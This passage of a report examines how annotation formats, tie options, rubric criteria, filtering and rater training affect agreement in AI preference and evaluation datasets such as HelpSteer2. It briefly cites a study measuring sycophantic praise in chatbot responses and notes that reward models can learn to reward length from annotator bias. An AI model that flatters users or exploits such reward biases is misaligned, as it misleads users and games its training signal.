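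*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested model judges on scales with different numbers of points, again with mixed results. For the sentiment of a text, three-point scales had the lowest correlations with human labels. For political leaning, three points worked better than 21, with a macro F1 (an accuracy score that gives each category equal weight) of 0.58 versus 0.48. This may be because the sentiment labels used for checking were averages across annotators and could take many values, while the researchers sorted political leaning into three categories.

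### Two small studies that point in opposite directions

Some comparisons show a higher kappa with fewer answer options, and others show a higher kappa with more. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tried to correct false answers from an Italian language model by altering its internal calculations. Two annotators labelled 25 of the new answers as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct. They gave the same label to 68%, with a kappa of 0.54. When the researchers reduced the labels to "corrected" and "not corrected", agreement rose to 84% and kappa to 0.68. One paragraph of the paper gives the five-label kappa as 0.45, but 0.54 fits the published counts much better.

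Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, reported a higher kappa for graded labels. Two of the researchers annotated 1,909 sentences from chatbot responses. Kappa was 0.62 for whether a sentence contained praise, and weighted kappa was 0.75 for how strong the praise was. This paper, too, is inconsistent about what it measured. Its appendix describes the 0.62 as agreement on a yes-or-no question, but its main text describes it as agreement on four categories.

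Davide and Collovà's annotators always chose from five labels, so the result doesn't show that people answer more consistently with two options. Plain kappa also treats a confusion between "unchanged" and "partly corrected" as a complete disagreement, and merging those labels removes that disagreement. The sample is also so small that the two-label kappa would move by about 0.08 if the annotators' agreement changed on one answer. The 95% interval for that kappa runs from roughly 0.4 to nearly 1.

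In the praise study, the gap mostly comes from comparing two different statistics, a correlation and a kappa. The two researchers' intensity scores correlated at 0.78. If two people with that correlation answered yes or no instead, with the cut at the midpoint, the earlier formula gives a kappa of 0.57. The observed kappa of 0.62 is about what we would expect if the annotators were equally consistent in both tasks.

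The choice of annotators mattered at least as much as the number of options in that study. Vennemeyer and colleagues also asked a yes-or-no question about whether the praise in a response was excessive. Kappa was 0.74 between two of the researchers, but 0.58 between two experienced teachers who had received only a definition of praise. Both pairs had the same two options, yet their kappas differed by more than those for graded and yes-or-no labels.

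### Ties and forced choices

An annotator may declare a tie because two responses are equally good, because they can't tell which is better, or because they don't want to think about it. A forced choice makes the annotator pick a response in all three cases.

People who can't declare a tie sometimes answer "I don't know" instead of choosing. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six interfaces with 360 participants, who judged either text summaries or edited photos. Two of the interfaces asked for a ranking, one with ties and one without, and both allowed "I don't know". For summaries, people gave that answer about six times as often when they couldn't declare a tie, though the plausible range is about two to 18 times. For photos the ratio was about two, which could be due to chance. Without an "I don't know"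 option, people who chose it would have had to guess. Decision time didn't differ significantly between the two ranking interfaces, so the study gives no evidence that forcing a choice saves time.

A ban on ties can raise or lower agreement, depending on why people use them. Suppose that two annotators pick the same winner 80% of the time when they both express a preference about responses that really differ:

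| Situation | Agreement with a tie option | Agreement when forced |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of pairs are equal, and both annotators recognise them | 86% | 71% |
| No pairs are equal, but each annotator avoids a decision on a random 30% | 48% | 80% |

Forcing annotators to choose between two equally good responses makes them guess, so they agree on those pairs only half of the time. If annotators have a preference but would hide it by marking a tie, forcing a choice recovers that preference. A researcher can distinguish the two situations by allowing ties and checking whether different annotators use them for the same pairs.

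Pairs of nearly equal responses are a problem for datasets with one label per pair. Broukhim and colleagues sorted prompts by how far apart a language model scored the two responses. Where the scores were closest, one person's ratings favoured the same response as the full panel's only 49% to 52% of the time. Where the scores were furthest apart, they agreed 76% to 78% of the time. Random guesses on close pairs will partly cancel out when a developer trains a reward model on many of them, but a habit that annotators share will not. If most annotators break ties in favour of the longer answer, the reward model will learn to reward length.

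However, an evenly split vote doesn't always mean that the two designs in a pair are nearly equal. Peng and colleagues invited their participants to reconsider the 106 pairs with the most even votes, 10 to 10 or 11 to 9. The thirteen who took part kept 92.7% of their earlier choices. They could see those choices, which probably made them look more consistent than they were. But they also gave reasons consistent with a real preference, such as a taste for dark or light designs. "About the same" would be a poor label for a pair if half of the annotators chose one design for a feature that the other half disliked.

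### Splitting helpfulness into yes-or-no criteria

Adding up yes-or-no checks, as hamel.dev recommends, produces a graded score again. For example, five checks give six possible totals. Many recent benchmarks work this way. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, each conversation has its own list of criteria, and a response gains or loses points for each one it meets. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

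Physicians can still disagree about whether a response meets a criterion when the only options are "met" and "not met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed these labels and left 81.8% of the variance unexplained. Knowing the physician or the criterion did little to help predict the label. No physician judged the same case twice, so the analysis can't distinguish a settled opinion from a momentary slip.

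In a review of legal evaluations, *SoK* (2026) notes that few rubric benchmarks report how much their human graders agree. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, reports 93.9% agreement between experts, but the experts were agreeing on whether the criteria are valid. They could still disagree about whether a response meets them.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, compares two and three answer options. Model judges matched human labels with a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no criteria, and 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also give partial credit. On the yes-or-no version, the best agreement between people was at least 12 to 17 percentage points higher than the best model judge's.

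The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell responses apart. Some of the gap comes from guessing, since random answers would score about 0.5 with two options and 0.33 with three. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0, the results are about 0.43 to 0.52 for two options and 0.29 to 0.35 for three, so two options still do better. But agreement alone can't show that partial credit is useless, because a response that meets half of a requirement is often better than one that ignores it.

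The wording of a criterion matters as well as the number of answer options. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two model judges apply 931 yes-or-no criteria to research reports. The judges disagreed on 28% of answers for criteria about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, a model judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no question about accuracy and 38% to 58% on graded criteria. Yet the highest kappa was for a graded criterion, naturalness, with a weighted value of 0.72. The kappa for accuracy was 0.64. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against using these results to rank the formats.

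Agreement on the parts doesn't automatically produce agreement on the whole. Suppose that two annotators each count how many of m criteria a response meets. They agree on each criterion with the same kappa, and any two criteria have a correlation of c across responses. If the annotators' errors are independent and responses meet all the criteria equally often, then

correlation between the two totals = (kappa + (m − 1)·c) ÷ (1 + (m − 1)·c)

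The numerator reflects the variation that the annotators share, and the denominator reflects all the variation in one annotator's totals. With 11 criteria and a kappa of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between totals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 |

A longer list of criteria makes the total much more reliable than any single answer if good responses tend to meet many criteria at once, because the real differences between responses add up. A longer list doesn't help if the criteria are unrelated, since those differences then average out as fast as the errors do.

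This benefit shrinks if annotators let their overall impression of a response influence every answer. Suppose this raises the correlation between one person's answers to different criteria from 0.2 to 0.3, but the other annotator doesn't share the impression. The correlation between their totals then falls from 0.83 to 0.63.

The results from the model judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's test are consistent with this pattern. Their kappa on single criteria was 0.53, and their total scores for each question had rank correlations from 0.54 to 0.82. They also ranked the three research systems in the same order, although only one judge found a statistically significant gap between the top two.

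People can also agree on every criterion and still disagree about which response is more helpful. For example, one surfing itinerary might include surfing on most days but no prices, while another lists prices but includes only two days of surfing. Two annotators could tick the same boxes and prefer different plans, because one has a tight budget and the other mainly wants to surf. A rubric that fixes the points for each criterion in advance removes this disagreement from the score. To find out whether those points reflect what annotators value, researchers would also have to ask the same annotators for an overall preference.

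## Agreement reported by preference datasets

Experiments that isolate the effect of format are rare, but many preference datasets come with an agreement figure. These figures can't show which format works best, because the datasets differ in almost everything else. Some of the highest figures come from labels that researchers had already filtered for agreement.

### Early datasets

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for OpenAI. Annotators marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Annotators preferred the same summary as researchers 77% of the time, regardless of confidence, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across the training data, two annotators agreed 72% of the time.

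Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between annotators and researchers only on pairs where both people had a preference. Leaving out the other pairs usually raises the agreement rate. Suppose two people compare 100 pairs, at least one person has no preference in 20 of them, and they pick the same winner in 60 of the other 80. Their agreement is 75% without the 20 pairs, but 60% if those pairs count as mismatches.

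For InstructGPT, OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairwise comparisons, so misjudging one response can make several of them wrong. The instructions encouraged ties, which the researchers dropped when training the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had selected them partly because their rankings matched the researchers' own. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Either the screening did little for agreement, or the second group ranked responses that were easier to tell apart.

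*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Anthropic had chosen its crowdworkers for writing quality, not for agreement. The crowdworkers also judged responses in conversations they had started, so they knew what they wanted from the model, while the researchers had to infer it. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. However, they had already removed every comparison marked with the weakest available preference, which should have raised agreement.

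Meta used a seven-point helpfulness scale to compare its chatbot with other models on about 4,000 prompts, with three annotators for each comparison. *Llama 2* (2023) reports agreement of 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, the weighted form of AC1, depending on which models the annotators were comparing. These figures come from evaluating finished models, so they don't measure agreement on the preferences that Meta used for training.

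*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. It defined agreement as the chance that two randomly selected people agree on a randomly selected question. Agreement defined this way depends heavily on which models are compared. The six ranged from LLaMA-13B, a small model without instruction training, to GPT-4, so many of the pairs must have been easy to judge. Chatbot Arena can't supply a comparable figure because its visitors vote on answers to their own questions, so two people rarely judge the same pair.

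### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,651 comparisons between long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. They had to choose one report and were encouraged to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which is what 71.4% agreement gives when chance agreement is 50%: (0.714 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5.

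Agreement was higher for law and regulation (kappa 0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). If chance agreement was 50% in each topic, two experts agreed on about 75% of the law reports and 67% of the arts reports. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since claims about law are easier to verify than judgments about art.

It's unclear whether the 71.4% describes labels from before or after quality control. The researchers resampled pairs that an expert had finished in under three minutes, and sent pairs that failed an audit to new experts. They also discarded pairs that still had no majority after a fourth expert joined. The last rule is puzzling because three forced choices always produce a majority.

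Several smaller evaluations from 2026 used other formats:

- In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), people compared 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care, with three annotators per pair and three possible labels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52.
- *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.658 for experts who compared automatically written survey papers and could declare a tie.
- Annotators in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. They agreed only 56.0% of the time, even though the researchers kept only people who had passed both attention checks.
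- In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), people rated conversations from 1 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction. Gwet's AC2 ranged from 0.52 to 0.87.
- *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) gives an ICC of 0.492 to 0.545 for one annotator, for ratings from 1 to 5 of how well models had interpreted a text.

The table below puts these figures next to those for the HelpSteer datasets. A dash marks a detail that doesn't accompany the figure.

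| Source | Format | Ties | Agreement | Annotators per item | Before or after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Nine-point preference, direction only | Left out | 77% with researchers; 72% between annotators | Usually 1 | Before |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses | Encouraged | 72.6% and 77.3% | – | – |
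| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Graded preference, direction only | Left out | About 63% with researchers | 1, plus researchers | After removing the weakest preferences |
| *Llama 2* | Seven-point comparison | – | AC2 0.37 to 0.55 | 3 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 helpfulness | Ratings, five levels | Equal scores possible | Weighted kappa 0.791 | 3 kept | After |
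| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Graded preference, six levels | No | Weighted kappa 0.489 | 3 to 5 | Before |
| The same labels | The same | No | Weighted kappa 0.878 | 3 kept | After |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Graded preference, six levels | No | Weighted kappa 0.890 | 3 kept | After |
| Lv and colleagues | Forced choice | No | 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 | 3 | Unclear |
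| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Side-by-side choice, three labels | Probably | Fleiss' kappa 0.52; alpha 0.59 | 3 | – |
| *DeepSurvey* | Side-by-side choice | Yes | Fleiss' kappa 0.658 | – | – |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Side-by-side choice | – | 56.0%; alpha 0.118 | – | After attention checks |
| *Clarify User Expertise* | Ratings, 1 to 5 | Equal scores possible | AC2 0.52 to 0.87 | – | – |
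| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | Ratings, 1 to 5 | Equal scores possible | ICC 0.492 to 0.545 | 1 (as calculated) | – |

### Why these figures can't rank the formats

Filtering accounts for the entire difference between the two agreement figures for graded preferences, 0.489 before filtering and 0.878 after. Both figures come from the same annotators and responses, so the format's place at the top of this table is not evidence that it is the most reliable.

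Agreement statistics aren't interchangeable. In the dementia-care study, the same labels gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59, because alpha treated the three possible labels as ordered. Percentages are even harder to compare with kappas. In the PairPref check by Lu and colleagues, 97.75% agreement came with a slightly negative kappa. Broukhim and colleagues warn that even percentages aren't directly comparable across studies.

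The choice of responses to compare can affect agreement as much as any other factor. In OpenAI's summarization project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model. This range is almost as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest percentages in the table, even though the format stayed the same. Lv and colleagues deliberately made their task harder by keeping only the two best reports for each question, since a model learns little about fine differences from a pair with an obvious winner. A forced choice between stronger and weaker reports would have produced a higher kappa.

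Annotators also differ in skill and in what they have to judge. Lv and colleagues' experts had passed a qualification test and judged whether a report answered a question. The people in *STATe-of-Thoughts* judged persuasiveness, which depends partly on what each reader already believes. We can therefore infer very little about the effect of format from the gap between 71.4% and 56.0%, and both studies may well have used the same format.

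### How HelpSteer2-Preference reached 0.878

Wang and colleagues describe each step between the raw preferences and the published ones, so readers can see where the agreement comes from. They numbered the six graded options −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, with negative numbers favouring the first response and positive numbers the second.

1. The labelling company Scale AI sent each pair to three to five annotators. Wang and colleagues excluded answers of "neither response is valid". Weighted kappa for the raw preferences was 0.489.
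2. For each pair, they kept the three preferences that were closest together, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number.
3. They removed the 10% of pairs in which even the three closest preferences were more than two points apart. Together with step 2, this raised kappa to 0.843.
4. They removed the pairs with a rounded average of zero, which made up 22% of those left. Kappa rose to 0.878.

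About 30% of the pairs were therefore not used for the reward model. Of the 7,118 that remained, 6,766 went into the training set and 352 into a validation set.

Suppose five annotators enter [−3, −1, 1, 2, 3]. Two prefer the first response, one of them strongly, and three prefer the second. The closest three preferences, [1, 2, 3], span two points, so the response pair stays in the dataset. Their average is 2, which the dataset records as the second response being "better". Only 4 of the 10 possible pairs of annotators agreed on the winner before filtering, but all three remaining annotators agree. If Wang and colleagues had averaged all five preferences, they would have got 0.4, which rounds to zero, and discarded the response pair.

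The two-point limit in step 3 cannot remove a pair with five preferences, because at least three of the five must favour the same response, and three preferences on the same side of the scale can't be more than two points apart. Adding annotators therefore makes it easier for a disputed pair to pass.

We can test how much agreement this procedure creates by applying steps 2 and 3 to random answers. Suppose that annotators ignore the responses and choose each of the six options equally often:

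| Annotators per pair | Weighted kappa before filtering | Pairs that survive | Weighted kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 28% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | About 0.89 |

With five annotators, pure guessing produces about the same kappa as the published dataset. The procedure finds a cluster of similar answers for every pair, and the clusters fall at different points on the scale, so the annotators appear to agree about each pair and the pairs appear to differ from each other.

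The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators clearly weren't guessing, because their raw kappa was well above zero and their preferences closely tracked the ratings they had given the same responses. The kappa of 0.878 isn't evidence of this, because it was calculated after this kind of filtering.

### The case for filtering

A developer training a reward model may still be right to filter, because one careless answer can distort an average. If four annotators enter [2, 2, 2, −3], the average of all four rounds to 1, "slightly better", while the three closest scores average 2. Pairs with an average of zero are also of little use for learning which response is better, and Wang and colleagues removed them because such uncertain preferences could add noise to training.

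The HelpSteer2 paper argues that label quality matters a lot. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, reward models trained on Anthropic's data, on the volunteer dataset Open Assistant or on the first HelpSteer dataset scored no more than 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A similar model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from filtering.

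In OpenAI's work on summaries, by contrast, Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence comparisons were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them still helped. Removing the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The researchers usually had only one label per comparison, so they couldn't filter by disagreement between annotators as Wang and colleagues did. Both results may be right, since a pair that five people disagree on probably contains less information than a pair that one person is unsure about.

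Even if filtering helps training, the filtered kappa shouldn't be quoted as the reliability of the labels. Reliability should help predict what would happen if someone collected the labels again, and a new annotator's preference isn't guaranteed to be close to two others. The relevant figure for one new annotator is therefore 0.489. If a developer averages several annotators, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.74 for three and 0.83 for five, treating weighted kappa as an intraclass correlation. Averaging could produce fairly reliable labels without removing any pairs, but even five annotators wouldn't reach 0.878.

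Filtering also complicates Wang and colleagues' comparison of the preferences with the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. The preferences had a kappa of 0.878 and the ratings 0.791, but part of that difference comes from removing preferences that averaged zero, which raised the preference kappa from 0.843. The ratings were not filtered this way, so responses with an average score in the middle of the scale stayed in the dataset. The scales also have different numbers of levels, and quadratic-weighted kappa tends to rise with that number.

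### HelpSteer3-Preference and its two vendors

HelpSteer3-Preference is much larger, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues used the same seven options and similar filtering, and reported a weighted kappa of 0.890. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and disputed pairs. A kappa calculated before the removal would help to separate its effect from those of recruitment and quality control.

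The paper compares its 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference. However, the 0.890 includes pairs with an average of zero, so the closest HelpSteer2-Preference figure is 0.843, and the improvement may be larger than it looks. The comparison is still inexact because the newer dataset also excludes every pair that any annotator marked as having no valid response, and such pairs may be unusually hard to agree on.

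The annotators didn't all use the scale in the same way. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and the company Translated supplied those for non-English prompts. In the table, the standard deviation measures how widely the final preferences spread across the scale. The last row gives the older dataset's kappa with averages of zero included.

| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Most common preferences | Standard deviation | Weighted kappa |
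|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and 2 | 2.04 | 0.896 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and 2 | 2.06 | 0.894 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and 2 | 1.92 | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 | 1.70 | 0.857 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 | 1.72 | 0.843 |

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, while Translated's annotators more often hedged with "slightly better". Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier. They came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT before April 2023, when models were weaker and users may have made simpler requests. If most models can handle an easy prompt, their responses will be closer in quality.

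Neither explanation alone fits all five rows. Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where preferences cluster near zero. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, but annotators gave strong preferences on them. Scale AI's training could have changed between the two projects, or differences between models could be easier to see in code. Researchers would need to have both vendors label the same pairs to find out.

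The way annotators use the scale also affects kappa, which compares their disagreement with the spread of their answers. We can estimate the disagreement by multiplying the variance of the final preferences by one minus kappa. This gives 0.43 for the general prompts and 0.41 for the multilingual ones. The estimate is rough because the variance comes from averages of three preferences, but it suggests that Translated's annotators disagreed about as much as Scale AI's. Translated's kappa is probably lower because its annotators gave fewer strong preferences.

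## What pilot studies and calibration change

Annotators can misread a question, use its scale differently or miss facts that others notice. Researchers can look for these problems in a pilot study and reduce some of them through calibration. Many projects report large gains in agreement afterwards, but few show how well the annotators would agree on new items. In some cases the annotators rescored items they had already discussed, and in others the researchers also removed labels.

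### From a draft question to a finished format

Suppose a team wants annotators to rate travel plans for helpfulness from 1 to 5. A sound sequence would be:

1. Draft the question, describe each level of the scale and write an example for each.
2. Have about ten annotators independently rate 30 to 50 varied plans, including awkward cases such as a polished plan for the wrong country.
3. Interview the annotators about the plans they disagreed on most.
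4. Revise the question, scale and examples.
5. Test the new version on fresh plans, ideally with some new annotators, and calculate agreement from their first answers.
6. Freeze the wording, so that all the labels in the main collection answer the same question.
7. Mix a few reference plans into each week's work and check whether scores for them drift.

The team needs the interviews to learn why annotators disagreed, because it can't tell from an agreement figure. If one annotator gives a surfing plan a 2 and another gives it a 4, one of them may have missed the last page, they may disagree about whether a plan needs prices, or they may want different holidays. The team can settle the question of prices with a rule, but a rule would only hide a difference in taste.

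A small pilot is useful for finding confusing questions. If a problem affects one item in ten, a random sample of 20 items has an 88% chance of including at least one example. Comparing formats takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 75% agreement, researchers would need about 330 items in each format, with two annotators per item.

*Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System* shows how a team can keep checking raters after training. Trainees rated videos of a family intervention and could work alone only after averaging an ICC above 0.70 with a lead rater over at least six sessions. One trainee never reached that threshold. The team kept checking the others regularly, but comparisons with a lead rater can't reveal a change in the lead rater's own standards, which comparisons with fixed reference scores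 can detect.

### A pilot that led to three different formats

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, used pilots to choose a separate format for each question. They work at Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Their annotators read the start of a conversation and two possible next turns, one by a professional writer and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. After two paid pilots, the researchers settled on these formats:

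| Question | Final format | What happened in the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two turns have the same content? | Five levels | Participants found five levels less confusing here than for style |
| Do they have the same style? | Three levels | Participants found five levels confusing |
| Is the model's turn a reasonable way to continue? | Yes or no | Annotators struggled to rank one reasonable turn above another |

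For the last question, Subasic and colleagues had also tried a scale with more levels and a side-by-side choice. They concluded that people see reasonableness as something a response either has or lacks, so forcing a comparison would add noise and lower agreement. This is plausible, but they give no agreement figures for the rejected formats and report only what participants told them and what they observed. Adding a tie option to the side-by-side choice might also have solved the problem.

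The main collection doesn't settle the matter either, because Subasic and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.33 for the whole dataset but no separate figures for the three questions. All five annotators gave the same answer in about a quarter of cases.

The yes-or-no question was also too easy for comparing models. Every model except a baseline that gave random replies scored well above 80% of the maximum, and the researchers ended up treating reasonableness mainly as a sanity check. A pilot should therefore test whether a format separates the responses researchers want to compare, as well as whether it is easy to use.

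The published instructions contain problems that another round of interviews might have caught. The description of the lowest style score includes a phrase about content, apparently copied from the other question. Annotators also had to give an unreadable turn a 3 for content, the same score as a turn with some overlap. Annotators who followed that rule would agree with each other, but nobody could tell from a 3 which kind of turn they saw.

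### Rescoring answers after a discussion

*ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) reports one of the largest gains from calibration. The benchmark tests whether an AI assistant learns how a user likes work to be done and applies it to a later task. A model judge scores each preference 0 if the answer ignores it, 1 if the answer follows it superficially and 2 if the preference really changes the answer. To check the judge, two annotators independently scored 30 answers, and their linear-weighted kappa was only 0.27. After they discussed where to draw the line between scores and rescored the same answers, kappa rose to 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.87.

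The discussion may have given the annotators a shared understanding of the scale that they could apply to new answers. It may also have settled arguments about particular answers, which would not help with new ones. If they had disagreed on 20 of 44 judgments, discussed 12 of those and remembered their decisions, they would then have agreed on 36 of the 44, or 82%, without learning anything general. Their actual agreement after the discussion was 80%.

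Yang and Liu acknowledge this and say the figures do not measure reliability on items kept out of the calibration. They also disclose that one annotator was both an author and a user whose preferences the benchmark tests. That annotator may have had more influence in the discussion, perhaps rightly, since they knew what they wanted from the assistant.

The model judge is a partial outside check because it took no part in the discussion. After calibration, its kappa with the two annotators was 0.52 and 0.53, and it gave lower scores on average than they did. Calculating the same figures for the annotators' original scores would show whether the discussion brought them closer to the judge or only to each other. A better test would be for the two annotators to score another 30 answers without discussing them.

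### Why agreement rose in HelpSteer2

In the HelpSteer2 ratings, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection and to 0.791 after a final round of filtering. The other qualities improved too:

| Quality | Initial kappa | Gain during collection | Gain from final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 |
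| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 |

Wang and colleagues made several changes during collection:

- They clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account.
- They used up to five annotators per response but kept only the three who agreed most.
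- Scale AI had people review every annotation at least twice and also ran automated checks.
- The vendor removed the work of annotators it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others.

In the final filtering, the researchers removed about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. In total, they and the vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

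Clearer guidelines should help the next group of annotators agree, but keeping only the closest labels can raise kappa even when annotators guess. Wang and colleagues made the changes together, had no comparison group, and didn't report kappa after each change, so we can't tell how much of the rise to 0.706 came from the clearer guidelines.

The final filter was based only on helpfulness. It raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and for correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. We would expect this pattern if the gains came from removing disagreements about helpfulness rather than from better annotation.

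The earlier gains were more even. Coherence, which the researchers mention clarifying, gained 0.22, and verbosity gained 0.19. A general cause, such as removing careless annotators, would fit this pattern. But the paper gives only examples of the clarifications, and others may have covered verbosity.

It would have been simple and useful to also report kappa for early and late batches separately, calculated from the first three labels on every response before any removals. If the responses in both batches were equally varied, a rise in kappa would suggest that the annotators had improved.

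### Entry tests

A project can also screen annotators before they start. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected preferences between pairs of images, most of them AI-generated. They first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs. Applicants then judged 20 of those pairs, chosen at random, and had to match the artists' answer on at least 16.

The chance of passing depends on how often an applicant would match the artists over many pairs:

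| Usual match with the artists | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

The test keeps out nearly everyone who guesses, but it is too short to reliably distinguish moderately good applicants from very good ones. A quarter of those who match the artists 70% of the time will pass, and more than a third of those who match them 80% of the time will fail. With 100 pairs and a pass mark of 80, only about 2% of the 70% group would pass.

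Ma and colleagues report an average convergence of 76.5% among their annotators, compared with 59.9% in the previous version of the dataset. The test may account for some of that improvement, but they also added high-quality photographs and images from newer models, which probably made some pairs easier to judge, and changed the number of annotators per pair. InstructGPT gives another reason to be cautious about crediting the test, because the annotators OpenAI hired without a screening test agreed with each other at least as often as those it had screened.

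### Training with a shared standard

Personnel psychologists have spent decades studying how to train people who rate employees. Their most successful method is frame-of-reference training, which teaches everyone the same standard for each score. A trainer explains the qualities to rate and gives examples of good and bad performance. Trainees then rate practice cases, and the trainer compares their ratings with experts' scores and explains the differences.

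An older way to train raters was to warn them against suspicious patterns, such as giving too many high scores or giving one person the same score for everything. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, describes a 1980 experiment on this method. Students who were warned rated less leniently than untrained students, but their ratings were further from the reference scores. Telling annotators to use the whole scale could also make their ratings less accurate if most of the responses really are good.

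Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined 29 studies and found that frame-of-reference training raised accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and found a smaller average effect of about 0.5. With an effect of that size, the average trained person is more accurate than about 69% of untrained people. The gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy.

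These studies usually measure accuracy as closeness to experts' scores. Training therefore has the same measured effect whether it corrects people's mistakes or teaches them to copy experts who merely have different tastes.

Training can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. In an experiment described in *Rater training*, teaching people about accurate rating improved their agreement but not their accuracy. Repeated practice did make ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the benefit.

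Results from medicine are mixed. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing. Reliability and validity tended to be higher with training, but not significantly. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial in which surgeons matched expert scores 88% of the time after long training and 80% after short training. With only 44 surgeons, that difference could have been due to chance.

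Gains are much larger in some studies without a control group. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the ICC for assessments of doctors' teaching rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. The training may well have helped, but practice or a different mix of teaching sessions could also have raised the ICC.

*The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* reports that intensive training may have increased agreement between psychiatrists but didn't change reliability. This can happen when training moves raters' scores closer together without making it easier to tell cases apart.

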